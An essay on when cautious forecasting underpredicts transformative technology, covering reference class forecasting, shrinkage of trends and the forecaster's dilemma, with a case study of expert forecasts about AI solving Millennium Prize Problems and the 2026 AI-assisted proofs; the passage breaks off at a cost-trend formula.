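# When cautious forecasting underpredicts transformative technology

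## What the outside view is and why it favours caution

People who study forecasting commonly recommend starting with the outside view, which means finding out how similar cases turned out before working through the details of the case at hand. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1970s while studying why plans run late, and several governments now use it to set budgets for large construction projects. It usually makes a forecast more cautious, because most plans achieve less and take longer than the planners expect.

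Cautious forecasts have repeatedly underestimated some fast-moving technologies. For years official bodies projected far less solar power than the world went on to build, even after earlier projections had proved too low. Skilled forecasters have made similar errors about artificial intelligence (AI). But other technologies fell well short of their forecasts, so making every forecast bolder would replace underestimates of some technologies with overestimates of others. It is unclear why advice that corrects overoptimistic plans should accompany such low projections, and whether anyone could have told beforehand which cases called for caution.

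### Two forecasts of the same project

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo distinguished the inside view from the outside view in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Someone who takes the inside view forecasts a case from its own details, such as the plan, the people and the foreseeable obstacles. Someone who takes the outside view sets those details aside and forecasts from the record of similar past cases. These past cases are called the reference class, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred among them. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, neglect past statistics, and so forecast too optimistically.

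*Beware the ‘inside view’* illustrates the difference with a committee that Kahneman assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the committee's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate, but he had not connected it with the question. The committee carried on and took eight more years to finish the book, which nobody used.

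For Kahneman the base rate is a starting point. A sensible person asked to guess the height of a woman in New York gives the average for women in the city, then raises the guess on learning that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team. Some popular versions of the advice leave out the second step. In the essay *Planning Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tells readers to ask how long similar projects took and to ignore whatever is special about their own, although he limits this to work that broadly resembles earlier projects. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures "surely a fluke" and rests his case on the general claim that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. Much therefore depends on the choice of class, and forecasters often disagree about it.

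His account of the delay also explains why the outside view tends to favour caution. The committee could not have foreseen the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic crises that held it up. Each was improbable, but there were many of them, and such surprises lengthen a project far more often than they shorten it. The record of finished projects includes their effects, which a plan leaves out, so a forecast based on the record gives a later finish and a higher cost. In a field where most surprises have sped things up, relying on the record would instead lead to a forecast of faster progress.

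### Evidence from plans and budgets

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go as planned, despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students finishing honours theses when they would submit them. Those who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their best estimate. Fewer than half met even the date they had given on the assumption that everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

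In a later experiment, the same researchers tested a remedy. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group simply predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished earlier assignments, which made little difference. A third group recalled the same history, then described how they might finish the new assignment at their usual time. Only the third group's predictions were not too optimistic on average. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, while the first group predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. Linking past experience to the new assignment removed the bias but did not make individual forecasts more accurate, since the typical miss was about two days in all three groups.

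Buehler and colleagues also found that the students would have been far too pessimistic if they had based their predictions on their usual finishing times alone, so some of their optimism was justified. Observers who predicted how long other people would take made more use of past experience and overestimated the time needed. An official body that forecasts an industry from outside is more like these observers than the students.

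These were students with small tasks, but Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, has documented the same optimism in railways and bridges. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), he reports that roads cost on average 20.4% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more and rail projects 44.7% more, and that forecasts did not become more accurate over the 70 years of data. He argues that bad data and crude models cannot explain this, because the errors they cause would average out near zero and shrink as methods improved. He blames optimism and what he calls strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs to win approval.

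His remedy is reference class forecasting. The planner picks a class of past projects broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. This moves the estimate part of the way toward the class average, which statisticians call shrinkage, and widens the range of outcomes to match the spread of the class. In an example from *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), a planner has to add 40% to a conventional rail budget just to reduce the risk of an overrun to 50%. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, and *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among later users.

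Flyvbjerg's database has since grown to more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that 91.5% of them ran over budget, over schedule or both, and that the mean cost overrun was 62%. Researchers at Boston University found a smaller average overrun of 40%, and a delay of almost two years, in separate data on energy projects. Overruns vary widely by type of project. According to Construction Briefing's *Megaprojects*, nuclear plants, hydroelectric dams and the Olympics are among the worst in Flyvbjerg's data, while roads, wind farms and solar farms, which builders repeat many times, overrun much less. A planner who used all energy projects as the reference class would have budgeted too much for a solar farm and too little for a reactor.

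This is strong evidence that outsiders should distrust a promoter's plan, but weaker evidence for caution in general, since most of these forecasts came from people with a reason to hope, or to pretend, that the project would be cheap. A forecaster with no such motive may have no optimism to correct. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies.

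### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Tournaments test the advice on people who are not forecasting their own work. Researchers can judge these forecasts by their calibration and their Brier score. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The Brier score measures how far each forecast was from the outcome. For a yes-or-no question, its original form is 2(p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 2, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

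Suppose 20 out of 100 possible events occur. A forecaster who gives each of them the base rate of 20% is perfectly calibrated and has an average score of 0.32, where lower is better. A second forecaster gives 80% to twenty of the events, of which sixteen occur, and 5% to the other eighty, of which four occur. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her average score is 0.14 because she can tell many of the likely events from the unlikely ones. When the exceptions are rare, failing to spot them barely affects the average score. If someone gives each of 100 technologies a 2% chance of transforming the economy and two of them do, she scores an excellent 0.04 without having singled out either one.

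The political psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large test of this kind, in which some 280 experts made about 28,000 predictions on politics and economics. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, write that the study showed experts had trouble beating an extrapolation of base rates on matters such as leader turnover, policy changes and economic indicators. They reject the summary, often given by commentators, that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

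Tetlock then led the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence services held from 2011 to 2015. Each year the project picked the most accurate 2% of its volunteers and called them superforecasters. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that about 70% of them kept that status the following year, so luck cannot explain most of their success. The best individual in the second year had a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.53 for random guessing.

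The project also randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module of about an hour, which covered base rates among other subjects. The training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. When trained forecasters noted which of the taught principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better accuracy. Kokotajlo points out that questions with a good reference class may be easier, which could explain this association. The randomised comparison avoids this problem, but it tests the whole module and cannot isolate the effect of base rates. Superforecasters start from the base rate, often average several reference classes, and then adjust carefully for the details of the case.

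Most of the tournament questions ran for less than a year, but a technology forecast may run for twenty. Tetlock said in a master class on the website Edge (2015) that hardly anyone in his earlier tournaments did appreciably better than chance on questions five years out, and that those who did were no better than simple extrapolation. Tetlock and colleagues later scored forecasts that reached 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not at predicting which borders would move. They had chosen variables that rarely change, with a base rate of change below 25% over 25 years. A forecaster who expects the present to last will usually be right on such questions, but the result gives little guidance for a quantity that doubles every few years.

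### The conservatism norm

Many forecasters have concluded from this work that, as a general rule, a forecast should stay near the base rate or the present state unless there is strong evidence for moving it. This rule, the conservatism norm, covers three practices, and a forecaster can follow one but not another.

Cautious forecasting can mean staying near the base rate or staying near the present state. For the textbook committee, staying near the base rate meant giving up a two-year plan and expecting at least seven years, with a large chance of failure. Staying near the present state means forecasting the same borders, the same leader or the same annual sales as today. The two practices give similar forecasts when past cases mostly stayed the same, but different forecasts when past cases grew. If sales of a product have risen by around 30% in nearly every past year, a forecast of flat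 sales is close to the present state but far from the base rate.

The remaining practice is to demand strong evidence for unusual claims, which probability theory can express exactly. The odds on a claim after new evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A claim with a base rate of 1% starts at odds of 1 to 99. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the odds to 20 to 99, or about 17%, so the norm rightly treats the claim as unlikely even after good evidence. But a second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength raises the probability to about 80%. A forecaster who still says 5% at that point may seem to be following the norm but has updated too little. Which claim counts as unusual also depends on the record. After twenty years of steady growth, the claim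 that growth will stop next year is the one that needs strong evidence.

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) faced the same conflict in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*. Their rule is to be conservative, which they first took to mean forecasting less change whenever the situation is uncertain. They dropped that version because existing knowledge sometimes supports a large change, as when a poor country has made big cuts in its barriers to trade and investment. They finally defined a conservative forecast as one that agrees with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past. They still want evidence from anyone who says that things are different now, and they cite the believers in Dutch tulips and dot-com shares as a warning.

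Armstrong and colleagues report that 102 of 105 papers with experimental comparisons support their guidelines. But most of those papers test practices such as combining several forecasts or breaking a problem into parts. The guidelines on when to modify a trend have less support. Eight papers cover series that are variable or unstable, and each of the other conditions has one paper or none. The review supports conservatism as Armstrong and colleagues define it, but offers little evidence that forecasters should mark down a steady trend.

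Loose use of the term "outside view" has blurred these differences further. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) objects that people now apply the term to many things besides reference class forecasting, including deference to others and reluctance to accept strange conclusions. The evidence from budgets and forecasting tournaments does not apply to that reluctance.

### What would count as systematic underprediction

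A transformative technology is one whose effect on society people compare with that of electricity or the industrial revolution. Advanced AI is the leading candidate. Solar power is a more modest case, but its forecasts are easy to check because they include numbers and dates and extend over many years.

Following Flyvbjerg's test for cost estimates, underprediction of transformative technologies is systematic when a forecaster's errors keep the same sign over repeated forecasts, even after the forecaster has seen how earlier ones turned out. Embarrassing quotations about technologies that succeeded are not enough to show this, because looking only at successes tends to turn up low forecasts. A single low probability also proves little, since events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% should happen one time in ten.

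Ten low forecasts in a row for one technology are closer to one observation than to ten, because they may all rest on a single mistaken assumption that the forecaster carried over from year to year. Such a run is good evidence of a fault in that forecaster's method, but much weaker evidence against cautious forecasting in general.

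## Choosing which past cases to compare with

A forecaster cannot tell from past data alone which reference class to use. Any case belongs to many classes, which usually have different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated it with invented figures about John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is wondering whether to move to Madeira. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen and helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Smith belongs to both groups, and both figures can be true.

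Smith could look for figures on English people with tuberculosis. This would follow the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's general rule of using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But a narrower class contains fewer cases, and perhaps nobody has recorded how English tuberculosis patients fare in Madeira. If so, Smith has only two broad classes whose statistics conflict, and he can't use Reichenbach's rule to choose between them.

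Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that this difficulty affects all the main accounts of probability, not only the one that defines probability as a frequency, as many philosophers had thought. Someone who thinks of probability as a degree of belief must still decide which facts about Smith to base the belief on. Hájek's answer is that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. Smith has one chance of improving given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and neither is his unconditional chance. This removes the question of which figure is the true one, but Smith must still choose one to act on.

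Choosing a poor reference class does little harm in Flyvbjerg's field, large projects, because the planner will still usually be right to expect an overrun. With a new technology, a forecaster may expect little change or an upheaval depending on which reasonable class they choose.

### What counts as an outside view

Kokotajlo objects to the term "outside view" partly because it hides the choice of past cases. From memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed the things people used the term for. They included deferring to others, extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and starting from a prior probability based only on intuition. Researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appears both on this list and on his list of things people call inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved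 a reference class.

Kokotajlo's main worry is that people will trust the other methods because of reference class forecasting's good reputation. Someone might suspect that AI researchers exaggerate, push back the expected date of advanced AI by a few years, and call this taking the outside view. But that person chose the size of the correction by intuition and may have ignored biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo wants forecasters to name the method they are using, so that others can ask which reference class they chose and why. He does not want them to give up any of the methods.

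In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky doubted that a change of name would help, because people could still pick whichever class gives the answer they want and call the result reference class forecasting. As a test, he proposed that if a new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy. In his view, the experiments that favour the outside view all concern new cases of the same kind as the old ones, such as predicting how late someone will be with Christmas presents this year from previous years.

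The test rules out many casual comparisons, but a class that is mixed enough can pass it too easily. A class containing the wheel, the printing press and antibiotics is so varied that almost any invention would fit in it. The outcomes vary just as much, so the class average is a poor guide to the next case. A forecaster therefore also needs to check how widely the outcomes in the class vary.

Another commenter replied that reference classes and analogies differ only in degree. Even in the Christmas example, a forecaster has to judge that this year resembles earlier ones and decide whether to count the last ten years or a whole adult life. The commenter accepted that these judgments are far easier than the ones about AI. The commenter seems right, which means that a forecaster cannot avoid using some inside knowledge when choosing a class.

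In another reply, a commenter defended the outside view on practical grounds, arguing that most intellectuals pay too little attention to it and that people who give up a poor outside view may replace it with a worse inside view. Kokotajlo answered that the evidence of neglect concerns reference classes, and that nobody had shown that people neglect the other methods on his list. Neither of them had data on what forecasters do when they abandon an outside view. A more modest suggestion in the same discussion was to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", since there is nearly always more than one.

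### How far the choice moves a forecast of AI

In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson of the grant maker Open Philanthropy tried to forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, using very little knowledge of how AI works. He defined AGI as AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a human at no greater cost. The simplest version of his model treats each year since 1956, when AI became a research field, as a trial that might have produced AGI but did not. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and each failure lowers the estimate of that chance.

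The model needs a starting value f, which is the chance one would have given to success in the very first year. After n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (1/f − 1 + n + m).

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. A forecaster who considers every possible success rate equally likely has to set f at 1/2, which gives a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, of AGI by the end of 2036. But setting f at 1/2 also means that, in 1956, she would have given even odds that the first year of research would produce AGI. Davidson thought this unreasonable and used reference classes to choose a better value for f.

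He considered ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, very high-impact technologies, developments that transformed work and society, and notable mathematical conjectures. The conjectures suggested a chance of about 1 in 170 per year. After weighing these, he favoured a value of f between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. The formula gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of about 1.5% at the low end, 4% in the middle and 9% at the high end. Reasonable people's estimates could therefore differ sixfold even if they used the same model and agreed on every fact about AI.

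The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. Far more researchers and computing power were devoted to AI in 2020 than in 1956, so a recent year arguably contained many more trials. Counting research effort or computing power instead of calendar years raised Davidson's result. His overall estimate was 8%, within a range from 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out most evidence about actual AI systems and offered the estimate as a starting point to be adjusted in light of that evidence.

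The economist Robin Hanson used a very different reference class in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that growth had gone through three modes, which he called hunting, farming and industry. In one of his fits, output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. The 6.3-year figure is the rate that the fitted curve approaches, and the economy has so far grown more slowly. Growth sped up by a factor of about 250 at the first transition and about 140 at the second. Another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days.

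Someone who uses only the years since 1950 would never make such a forecast. World output grew by a few percent in a typical year of that period, so the obvious forecast is that it will continue to do so. This class has better data and many more observations than Hanson's, but they all come from a single growth mode, so they cannot show how often modes change. Hanson's class includes only two changes of mode, and he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. Two cases are enough to show that growth has sped up enormously before, but too few to support a probability that it will happen again soon.

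### Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Forecasters have given probabilities and dates for AI solving another, along with their reasons, so readers can see which past cases they relied on and compare their forecasts with later events.

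The largest set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Tetlock helps to run. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, conducted in August and September 2025. Respondents gave the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

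Many of those with low forecasts pointed out that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. The base rate depends on when counting starts. From 2000 to 2025, the problems spent a combined total of about 150 years unsolved, which gives one solution per 150 problem-years. But most of the problems are much older than the prize. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, put their average age at roughly 100 years, which gives one solution in about 700 problem-years. The table applies both rates to the six remaining problems from September 2025 and compares the results with the forecasts.

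| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution per 150 problem-years | 9% | 19% | 46% |
| One solution per 700 problem-years | 2% | 4% | 12% |
| Median expert in LEAP | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The base rates in the table give the chance that anyone solves a problem, with or without AI. The choice of starting date alone changes the figure for 2030 by a factor of more than four. Both dates are defensible. The prize may have drawn more effort to the problems after 2000, which favours the shorter period, but one success is very little evidence for any rate. The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are close to the higher base rate, although the panelists' written reasons give no sign that many of them calculated it.

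Panelists with high forecasts mostly ignored the history of the problems or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. They instead compared the problems with things AI had recently learned to do. AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and were improving quickly on FrontierMath, a benchmark that scores AI systems on very hard mathematical questions. The sceptics answered that olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career without a result. AI systems were still solving fewer than 10% of the questions in FrontierMath's hardest tier. In effect, the sceptics applied Yudkowsky's test and judged that a problem nobody had solved was too different from problems with known answers.

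Panelists also disagreed about what kind of AI the task would need. Those with high forecasts expected steady improvements to existing language models to be enough, especially with help from mathematicians and proof-checking software. Several with low forecasts thought that such models could only recombine known methods, and that a solution would require new concepts and perhaps an entirely new AI design. Both are inside views because they rest on theories of how AI works, and the history of the problems could not settle the disagreement.

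Panelists also disagreed about a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. The press later identified it as the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Panelists with high forecasts often cited his statement as strong evidence. The others generally did not mention it or dismissed it as corporate promotion. One of them cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was still very far from contributing anything serious.

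Mayland explained his forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He noted the slow historical record and said he did not know how relevant the benchmarks were. The statement by Hassabis influenced him most, and he judged it by asking whether Hassabis was a serious person. He then imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. He concluded that he was more likely to be underestimating progress, since the AI that DeepMind was already using would not get worse. He settled on 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040. He gave only 2% for 2027 because of the prize rules, not the mathematics.

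Other forecasts were lower or later. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel, gave a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new.

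The forecasting site Metaculus put the question in two other forms. In *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (Metaculus, 2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, but for a stricter event, which requires an AI to work independently and a refereed journal to publish the proof. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) sets no date, and 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next problem. Someone could accept that figure and still expect no solution for decades.

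### The proofs of 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth flow governed by the Navier-Stokes equations can develop a singularity, a point where the solution stops being smooth, within a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of mathematicians at the company. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a written account and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

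A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, followed on November 20. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the result.

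Both proofs came less than fifteen months after the LEAP survey closed, and about 28 years before the median date in the survey of AI researchers. Hassabis named the right problem and his date was only about two months too early, although a rival company solved it first. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw this progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". But once the answer is known, it is easy to find someone who predicted it, so these successes are weak evidence that other forecasters should have believed Hassabis or Schmidt at the time.

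The base rates failed partly because they measured how fast human mathematicians solve such problems. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI's effort took about 88 hours and grew from roughly 100 agents to as many as 10,000 working at once. That is up to 880,000 hours of work, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. Nobody knows how an hour of an agent's work compares with an hour of a mathematician's, but Davidson's point about trials still applies, because a rate per calendar year will be too low if the effort per year suddenly multiplies.

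An inside view would not necessarily have produced a better forecast. OpenAI started its new model on all six remaining problems at the beginning of September, and The Pioneer quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." The people who knew the system best were apparently surprised by what it did within days. Mayland had no such access in 2025, but he reached a higher forecast than most of the panel by combining the historical record with his judgment of how much weight to give Hassabis's statement.

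### Solving a problem and winning the prize

None of this makes the low forecasts for 2027 wrong. Mayland pointed out that LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires publication in a suitable outlet, normally a refereed journal, then a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Recognition by the end of 2027 would therefore have required publication by the end of 2025, only a few months after the panel answered in August and September of that year. For the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between publication and the award.

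Because of this detail, a forecaster could earn an excellent Brier score on the question as written and still be badly wrong about AI. If the 2027 question resolves as "no", which the rule makes almost certain, Mayland's 2% scores 0.0008 and the median expert's 10% scores 0.02, both close to perfect. If the question had asked only whether AI would help to prove one of the conjectures by then, the same answers would score 1.92 and 1.62, close to the worst possible.

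Readers therefore can't infer the panel's view of AI directly from its answers. The chance of official recognition by the end of 2030 can't be higher than the chance of publication by the end of 2028, so Mayland, who knew the rule, must have put the chance of a published solution by 2028 at 40% or more. Some of the experts who said 20% for 2030 may also have expected a solution quite soon and a long delay before the prize. Others evidently ignored the delay, since 10% for 2027 is hard to justify given the rule. Mayland suspected that the fine print had lowered the panel's 2030 forecasts, and he thought this could be fair.

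The researchers surveyed in 2024 cannot blame the prize rules if, as Todd describes it, the question was when AI would solve a problem. Todd calls his own 7% "woefully off", and the reasons he gives for it are about mathematics, not the prize rules. Both forecasts are better evidence of underprediction than LEAP's figures for 2027. But a median of 2054 leaves half the probability on earlier dates, so a single early success would not have proved it badly calibrated.

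The question for 2030 is still open. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as apparently settled and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". If a journal published the proof at the end of 2026, recognition could come at the end of 2028, but a delay as long as the one for the Poincaré conjecture would run well past 2030. There may also be disagreement over credit. The Pioneer reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, and that OpenAI acknowledges their priority on one of them. The company has said it will not claim the prize, and the rules allow the institute to make no award if it cannot decide who deserves one.

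The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may take longer still. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no paper that a person could read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Clay Mathematics Institute can relax its conditions on where a solution appears if experts advise that it is probably correct, but the two-year wait begins only with publication. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026), the institute accepted that a proof had been found and formally verified, and said that the path from there to rigorous human understanding would "undoubtedly be arduous".

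## Assuming no change, some change or a continuing trend

After choosing a reference class, a forecaster still has to decide how far to trust the case's own history. Suppose sales of a new product have grown by 40% a year for five years, and she wants to forecast sales five years from now. A no-change forecast keeps sales at their present level. Trend extrapolation continues the 40% growth for another five years. A damped trend lies between the two, with sales growing more slowly.

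Because growth compounds, forecasters usually damp its logarithm. The natural logarithm of 1.4 is about 0.336, and halving it gives growth of 18% a year. The table shows what each rule predicts, as a multiple of present sales, and how far it falls short if growth continues at 40%.

| Rule | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.0 (81% too low) | 1.0 (97% too low) |
| Half the growth rate | 2.3 (57% too low) | 5.4 (81% too low) |
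| Full trend | 5.4 | 28.9 |

If growth stops tomorrow, the no-change forecast is exactly right and the full-trend forecast is more than five times too high after five years. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) shows that the inflation-adjusted price of coal has stayed within a factor of about three for 150 years, with no long-term trend. By contrast, the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 over 57 years. It is hard to tell early on which of these patterns a technology will follow.

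### Why a lower growth rate can reduce average error

Shrinkage offers a compromise, and a short derivation shows how large it should be. Suppose each product in the class has its own long-run growth rate g, measured in logarithms. Across the class these rates have an average M and a variance B. A few years of sales give the forecaster an estimate x of the product's rate, but good and bad luck also affect those years, so x differs from g by a random amount with variance S, the sampling variance. She forecasts the growth rate as

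M + w(x − M),

where w is the weight she puts on the product's own record. A weight of 1 gives the full trend, and a weight of 0 gives the class average.

Two things can now go wrong. Trusting the record lets luck into the forecast, which adds w²S to the average squared error. Pulling the estimate toward the class average hides real differences between products, which adds (1 − w)²B. The sum of the two is smallest when

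w = B / (B + S).

If the variances B and S are equal, the best weight is one half, and the average squared error is half of what either the full trend or the class average would give. If the average product in the class also does not grow, the best policy is to halve the 40% growth rate.

This result applies to the average over the class, and it treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad. If an electricity grid operator would lose far more from being unprepared for fivefold growth than from overbuilding, it has reason to plan for more growth than the formula gives.

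The best weight also rises as the record gets longer, because sampling variance falls. If the right weight is 1/2 after five years, it is 2/3 after ten years and 4/5 after twenty. For a product that keeps growing at 40%, the forecast growth rate should rise from 18% to 25% and then 31%, and the shortfall in the five-year forecast should shrink from 57% to 43% and then 29%. This assumes each product's underlying rate is stable. If rates drift, old years carry less information and the weight should stop rising at some point.

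The choice of class affects the forecast by changing M, the typical rate for the class. In Farmer and Lafond's data, solar modules became about 10% cheaper each year, while the typical improving technology became about 7% cheaper. Moving the solar rate halfway toward 7% barely changes the forecast. Moving it halfway toward zero, which is roughly the right rate for a class of all technologies, cuts the expected yearly fall to 5%. After 17 years, modules would cost 24% of their starting price in the first forecast and 43% in the second.

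### Judging forecasts by the technologies that took off

A forecaster who shrinks her growth estimates toward the class average by exactly the right amount will still underestimate the fastest growers. If a product's true growth rate is g, her forecast will be too low by (1 − w)(g − M) on average, where M is the class average and w is the weight she gives the product's own observed growth. She will also overestimate the slowest growers, so her errors cancel over the whole class. But someone who later lists the transformative technologies will choose only from the fastest growers, and will find that nearly every forecast for them was too low.

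Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Part of each outcome could be known in advance, but the rest, which accounted for two thirds of the variance, was chance. A perfect forecaster used everything that could be known, an uninformed one always predicted the overall average, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to every perfect forecast. Their average errors were 0.64, 0.80 and 2.51, respectively. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist had the lowest average error of the three, at 1.16, compared with 1.35 for the perfect forecaster. The paper's formulas imply that, for any outcome that large, the perfect forecast is too low about 99% of the time.

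The same thing happens outside simulations. Lerch and colleagues note that after the 2007–08 financial crisis, the press praised economists who had predicted it. They also note that in 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official over the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. Another court later acquitted the scientists. If people check forecasts only after disasters, always predicting disaster is a good way to build a reputation.

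A list of transformative technologies that experts underestimated doesn't prove that the experts forecast badly. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted, then averaging the outcomes in each group. For technology, this would mean collecting every product that forecasters expected to grow by about 18% a year and checking whether average growth was close to 18%. The forecasts could pass this check even if a few of the products grew by 40%. The check requires old forecasts for forgotten products, which are much harder to find than old forecasts for solar panels.

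Two other kinds of evidence can show that a forecaster was at fault. The first is a sign, available at the time, that separated the fast growers from the rest. A forecaster who ignored it was using too broad a class, and she was at fault even if she made only one forecast. The second is a failure to learn from repeated errors. Forecasting too low each time is not quite enough to show this. In the example above, the forecasts for a product growing at 40% are too low after five, ten and twenty years, even though the forecaster applies the best available weight each time. But her errors should shrink over time. A forecaster who still halves the growth rate after twenty years, and is still 57% too low, has not been learning from the record.

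### Cost trends as formulas

Most tests of trend extrapolation use the cost of products, because long records exist for many of them. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared several formulas, of which two are in common use. Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, who observed that the number of components on a chip kept doubling. In its general form, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

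cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−at).

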